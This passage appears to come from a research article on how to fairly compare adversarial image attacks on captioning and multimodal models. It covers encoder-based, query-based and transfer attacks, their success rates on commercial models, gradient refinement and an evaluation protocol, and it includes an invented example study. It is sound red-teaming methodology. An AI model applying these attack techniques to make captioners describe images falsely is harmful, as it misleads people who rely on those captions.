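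Repeated runs can also inflate a success rate if the experimenter counts an image as a success whenever any run succeeds. If each run independently succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of three runs will succeed about 78% of the time. Counting this way is fair when the attacker can check the captions and keep the best image. A transfer attacker who posts a single picture can't do that, so their success rate should be averaged over runs.

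## Can attacks that assume different knowledge be compared at all?

Attacks that assume different knowledge can be compared if only one thing changes at a time. A test of which method is better should give both attackers the same knowledge. Researchers can then measure how much a piece of knowledge helps by running the same attack with and without it, keeping everything else unchanged. When a paper reports that a new attack with little knowledge beats an older one with more, the method and the knowledge have both changed, and often the targets too.

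In a model-stealing attack, the attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) takes the stricter view that comparing two such attacks makes sense only if both assume the same knowledge. It sorts 47 papers on stealing image classifiers into 24 groups by what the attacker is assumed to know. No group has more than 11 papers, and a quarter of the groups are empty. The rule is sensible for ranking methods, but applied strictly, it would also rule out asking how much an image encoder helps an attacker. A developer deciding whether to reuse a public encoder would want to know that.

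### Does Ask, Attend, Attack beat attacks that know the encoder?

Zeng and colleagues report, with some surprise, that their text-only attack outperformed two attacks that use the victim's own encoder. The table shows their results at the larger perturbation limit, measured as the similarity between the caption and the target sentence.

| Attack | METEOR, ViT-GPT2 | METEOR, Show-Attend-and-Tell | SPICE, ViT-GPT2 | SPICE, Show-Attend-and-Tell |
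|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 0.201 | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.179 |
| Encoder only (Lapid and Sipper) | 0.414 | 0.382 | 0.320 | 0.299 |
| Encoder and queries (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.433 | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.311 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | 0.696 | 0.855 | 0.634 | 0.786 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack with random target words | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.412 | 0.376 |

Ask, Attend, Attack normally builds its target sentence from words that the captioner already produces for altered copies of the same picture. When it uses random words instead, its METEOR score falls below those of both rivals on both captioners. On ViT-GPT2, the score drops by 0.298, more than the attack's original lead of 0.263 over the better rival. Zeng and colleagues similarly conclude from their own figures that an easier target contributes more to the attack than the attention map does.

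The results don't establish that the encoder-based attacks are better, because the paper doesn't specify which target sentences the rival attacks used. If the rivals used the same reachable targets, the lead of 0.263 is a fair result for easy targets, and the last row of the table isn't comparable with the rivals' results because its targets were harder. If the rivals used random targets, the last row is the fair comparison and the lead disappears. Running the encoder-based attacks on both sets of targets would have settled this.

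The last row also beats both rivals on SPICE, on both captioners, and its METEOR deficit is small. On ViT-GPT2, the METEOR deficits are 0.016 and 0.035. The paper doesn't give the number of images attacked, but if it was 100 per row, the reported standard deviations would put the margin of error on a difference at about 0.06. The fall from 0.696 to 0.398 is far too large to be chance. So the results support the claim that much of the attack's score depends on target difficulty, but they don't show which attack is better on hard targets.

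In one of the two comparisons, the gap between 0.433 and 0.696 must come from the methods, the targets or the number of queries, rather than from what the attackers know. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' two-stage attack has the encoder and can also query the captioner. With enough queries, this attacker could ignore the encoder and run Ask, Attend, Attack.

The table also has no row for an attacker with full access to the captioner, so readers can't see how much less either kind of attack achieves than one with full knowledge. Such an attack would probably do well, judging by Parekh's white-box results on BLIP, another transformer captioner.

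### The case for letting the attacker choose

Zeng and colleagues treat the choice of a reachable sentence as part of their method, which is fair for some attackers. Someone who wants any caption about animals can pick an easy sentence. The person posting the flooded street has much less choice, because the caption has to hide the flood. When an attacker is free to choose the sentence, rival attacks should have the same freedom. An encoder-only attacker, for example, could generate ten pictures on the theme and keep whichever works best.

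Their other argument is semantic loss: an encoder-based attacker has to turn the target sentence into a picture, which loses some of its meaning. Huang, Luo and colleagues offer some independent support in *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (2026). They computed two gradients for each of 200 photographs, one pulling the photograph's features towards a generated picture of the target sentence and the other pulling them towards the sentence itself. The two gradients pointed in opposing directions for 15.5% of the photographs at the first step, 76.5% at step 150 and 83.5% at step 299.

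They attribute the conflict to details in the generated picture that the sentence never mentioned. That is plausible, but a real photograph also contains many details that no short sentence covers, and they don't report the same measurement for real photographs. Their remedy is to remove the part of the picture's gradient that opposes the text. With g_I for the picture's gradient and g_T for the text's,

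refined g_I = g_I − [(g_I · g_T) / ‖g_T‖²] × g_T, whenever g_I · g_T is negative

The attack then follows a weighted average of the refined gradient and g_T. Huang and colleagues report that this raised success on GPT-4o by up to 14% over earlier methods, to 96%, so semantic loss seems to be partly a weakness of the older methods and not an unavoidable result of working through an encoder. The remedy needs a text encoder matched to the image encoder, as in CLIP. ViT-GPT2's image encoder has no matching text encoder, so an attacker would need another way to use the sentence.

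### Time, queries and the best of ten

Zeng and colleagues timed all three attacks on single examples:

| Attack | Time to stable CLIP similarity | Time to stable METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 29 s (0.82) | 62 s (0.34) |
| Encoder and queries | 97 s (0.85) | 119 s (0.49) |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | 151 s (0.951) | 179 s (0.75) |

Ask, Attend, Attack argues that the extra time is acceptable because an attacker is rarely in a hurry. That's reasonable, but it applies to competing attacks too. The encoder-only attack could run five times, with five different target pictures, in the 151 seconds that Ask, Attend, Attack needs, which might recover some of the lost meaning.

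The number of queries an attack needs matters more than its running time. Ask, Attend, Attack needs at least about 1,900 queries per image, while the encoder-only attack needs none. If a service allows only 100 queries, the ranking could easily reverse.

The comparison also depends on the perturbation limit. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the average change from 25 to 15, the score for Ask, Attend, Attack on ViT-GPT2 fell by 0.140, while the better rival's fell by only 0.025. If both trends were linear, the two attacks would score the same at an average change of about 2. There is no particular reason to expect linear trends, but attackers would prefer small perturbations, and the table doesn't cover them.

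The reporting of repeated runs is also ambiguous. According to the paper's appendix, Zeng and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, took the "optimal performance" for each, and computed the mean and standard deviation. This could mean that they took the best candidate image from each run and averaged over the ten runs, which is harmless because a text-only attacker can read the captions and keep the best one. It could also mean that they kept the best of ten runs for each image. The checklist submitted with the paper lists only the mean and standard deviation of ten repeated experiments, which fits the harmless reading better.

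The difference could be large. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of ten runs is on average 0.15 above the mean. An attacker would also need ten times as many queries to get that score. Picking the best run would help a search that starts from random images more than a gradient attack that gives nearly the same result each time.

At least one of the reported standard deviations must be wrong. For Ask, Attend, Attack on ViT-GPT2, the paper gives a CLIP similarity of 0.952 ± 0.29. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, as the paper describes them, then

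standard deviation ≤ √[(1 − 0.952) × 0.952] = 0.21

This doesn't affect the averages but is a reason not to rely on the error figures. The per-image results from each run would resolve both problems.

### Removing one piece of knowledge

The same paper contains a much cleaner experiment. Zeng and colleagues kept the two encoder-based attacks and replaced the victim's encoder with CLIP's.

| Attack | Victim | Unaltered | With victim's encoder | With CLIP's encoder |
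|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | ViT-GPT2 | 0.201 | 0.414 | 0.206 |
| Encoder only | Show-Attend-and-Tell | 0.210 | 0.382 | 0.211 |
| Encoder and queries | ViT-GPT2 | 0.201 | 0.433 | 0.221 |
| Encoder and queries | Show-Attend-and-Tell | 0.210 | 0.401 | 0.219 |

On ViT-GPT2, the encoder-only attack raised METEOR by 0.213 with the right encoder and by 0.005 with CLIP's, so it lost about 98% of its effect. Only the encoder changed, so that change almost certainly caused the loss. Queries recovered very little of the lost effect.

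Researchers in other fields use the same design. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses as its baseline an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training settings, then tests attacks by someone who knows only the architecture. Readers can compare the results with the baseline to judge how much not knowing the settings weakens an attack.

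A removal experiment with one fixed attack can still exaggerate the value of knowledge, because a real attacker who lost the encoder would switch to a method that suits the new situation. What a developer wants to know is

value of the encoder = best score with it − best score without it, all else equal

Recent transfer attacks suggest that the second term can be much higher than the CLIP swap implies. O-Attack, from *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used only CLIP surrogates and succeeded on an average of 77.1% of pairs across ten commercial models. Several things could explain why CLIP was useless in the swap experiment but effective in this one.

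Distortion can be ruled out because O-Attack changed pixel values by about 9 grey levels on average, while the attacks in the CLIP swap could change them by up to 25.

Newer victim models don't seem to be easier to attack in general. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, the first stage of Zhao and colleagues' attack scored close to zero on commercial models under five optimisation settings.

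Better methods clearly matter. With a single CLIP surrogate, O-Attack still succeeded on 60.0% of pairs across six commercial models. Chain of Attack, an older method that also uses one CLIP surrogate, averaged 0.6% across the ten models. The two may have used different CLIP models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The attacks that Zeng and colleagues adapted had no random crops or other features meant to help transfer.

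O-Attack has an easier goal because it copies a real photograph and doesn't have to turn a sentence into a picture. It also counts as successful at a similarity of 0.5, and the judge's instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. In one example, the source was a motorboat and the target was sheep in a field. Several models described sheep in the back of a red truck, and some included the name "Yamaha" on its side. A judge might well pass such a caption, though it would score poorly against a target sentence about a field.

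Attacks can differ in how similar the surrogate is to the victim. ViT-GPT2's encoder was trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21k, whereas CLIP was trained on captioned images. Commercial encoders may be closer to CLIP, but outsiders can't check this.

Running O-Attack on ViT-GPT2, with the same targets as in the CLIP swap, would separate the effect of the attack method from that of the model being attacked. The existing evidence suggests that differences in results come more from the attack's method and goal than from any special weakness of commercial models.

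### A protocol for comparing attacks

1. **State the assumptions.** List what each attacker has under the eight assumptions given earlier, along with the goal and the limit on the image. Oliynyk and colleagues had to work out most threat models from the experiments themselves, because few papers defined one and some didn't follow the one they defined.
2. **Fix the images and sort the targets by difficulty.** Use one copy of the captioner and the same photographs for every attack. Before running any attack, caption 200 randomly altered copies of each photograph. Call a target near if all its main words turn up in those captions, middle if some do, and far if none do. Score the unaltered photographs against every target.
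3. **Tune every attack equally.** Give each one the same number of trial settings on a separate set of photographs.
4. **Compare within a level first.** Find the best attack for each set of assumptions before comparing across sets.
5. **Remove knowledge one item at a time.** Replace the victim's encoder with a public one, or take away the queries, and leave the rest alone. Retune after each removal.
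6. **Charge for queries and computing.** Include the queries spent on choosing a target.
7. **Report curves with uncertainty.** Plot success against distortion and against queries, separately for each band of difficulty.

The middle band exists in practice. When Zeng and colleagues mixed words from two lists to make "a camera is flying through the air", the captioner answered "a man is holding a camera", which they rated between a success and a failure. The random alterations used to sort targets resemble a text-only search, so the bands may describe difficulty better for an attacker using that search than for one with the encoder. Reporting the distance between image features as well would help.

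An experimenter should also fix the success check in advance, because the choice of check can change which attack ranks higher. On one task in *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that includes attacks on text, TextFooler had a higher raw success rate than DeepWordBug, but a substantially lower one after a check that the edited text still had the same correct label. For captions, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ask GPT-4o whether a description mentions or implies each of three keywords. Counting implied words makes it easier for an attack to succeed than requiring the words themselves.

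On the fourth step, Wang and colleagues give similar advice for transfer attacks on classifiers, although they group attacks by type of method rather than level of knowledge. They warn that comparisons across categories may mislead, and suggest testing whether methods from different categories work well together. Captioning attacks could be tested the same way, since an attacker with both the encoder and queries can start with an encoder-based attack and continue with a text-only search.

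Accounting for computing time can change a comparison even between attacks at the same knowledge level. O-Attack has a success rate of 81.4% on six commercial models but takes about 245 seconds per image. The next-best attack, MPCAttack, reaches 69.7% in 79 seconds. With fewer crops, O-Attack takes 86 seconds and reaches 71.7%, so most of its lead of nearly 12 points comes with the extra time. For queries, Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the budget, the most an attack may use, from the number it needs. Both are worth reporting, because an attack with a budget of 2,000 queries may have finished after 300.

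### An invented study in which the ranking reverses

Suppose an experimenter compares two attacks on an open captioner. In the encoder attack, the attacker knows the encoder and makes no queries. In the query attack, the attacker sees only captions and may submit 2,000 images. The experimenter tests both attacks on 300 photographs, each with one target per band. All the numbers are invented.

| Target band | Unaltered images | Encoder attack | Query attack |
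|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 5% | 60% | 85% |
| Middle | 1% | 50% | 40% |
| Far | 0% | 45% | 10% |
| All three | 2% | 52% | 45% |

If the query attack could choose near targets while the encoder attack was given middle and far ones, the query attack would appear to win by 85% to 47.5%. When both are tested on the same 900 targets, the encoder attack leads by 52% to 45%. That lead depends on the mix of targets. The query attack leads when more than about 47% of the targets are near and the rest are split evenly between middle and far.

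The ranking also reverses along the curve of success against queries. Suppose the query attack succeeds on only 35% of near targets when it can submit at most 200 images. The encoder attack then leads in every band at that limit.

The encoder attack leads by ten points in the middle band. If only the encoder attack succeeds on 90 photographs and only the query attack succeeds on 60, the earlier formula for paired results gives a 95% margin of about eight points, so the lead is probably real but could be small.

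Next, the experimenter tunes the best available attack for each of five attackers, still on middle targets:

| The attacker has | Success |
|---|---|
| The whole captioner | 96% |
| The encoder and 2,000 queries | 62% |
| The encoder, no queries | 50% |
| 2,000 queries and public surrogates | 40% |
| Public surrogates only | 20% |

Access to the encoder raises an attacker's score by 30 points without queries (from 20% to 50%) and by 22 points with 2,000 queries (from 40% to 62%). The gain is smaller with queries because they already provide some of the same information. The experimenter can also use the table to check for a poor search. An attacker with both the encoder and queries could have run the query attack and scored 40%, so a score of 35% would show that the search was poor.

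### Is this affordable on commercial models?

Running the query attack on all 900 targets takes up to 1.8 million queries. At $0.00127 per query, the GPT-5 price used in the earlier cost estimates, that is about $2,290, and five runs would cost over $11,000. At one query per second, a single run lasts about three weeks, and the company may change the model during that time without notice. *One Attack to Fool Them All* warns that repeated tests may give different outputs even with the same model name and prompt.

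An experimenter doesn't have to run the whole protocol there. Nearly all the cost comes from the query attack. Testing a transfer attack on the same 900 targets takes one query per target and costs a little over a dollar, before the judge's fees. Limiting the query attack to 100 photographs, with only near and far targets, would cut a single run to 400,000 queries and about $510.

Changes to the model are harder to deal with than the price. If the experimenter mixes the attacks in random order, an update affects all of them about equally. Running one attack in March and another in April could produce a false ranking if the model is updated in between. The experimenter can also have the model caption the same 50 unaltered and 50 altered pictures every day. A sudden change in those captions shows that the model has changed, and the experimenter should then keep the results from before and after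 separate. Saving every raw response with its date lets others apply a different success check later, even if the model no longer exists.

Outsiders can't carry out the whole protocol on a closed model, because they can't give an attacker its encoder and measure how much it helps. The developer can measure this and could publish the result without releasing the weights. Everyone else has to measure it on open captioners and accept that the figure for a commercial model may be quite different.
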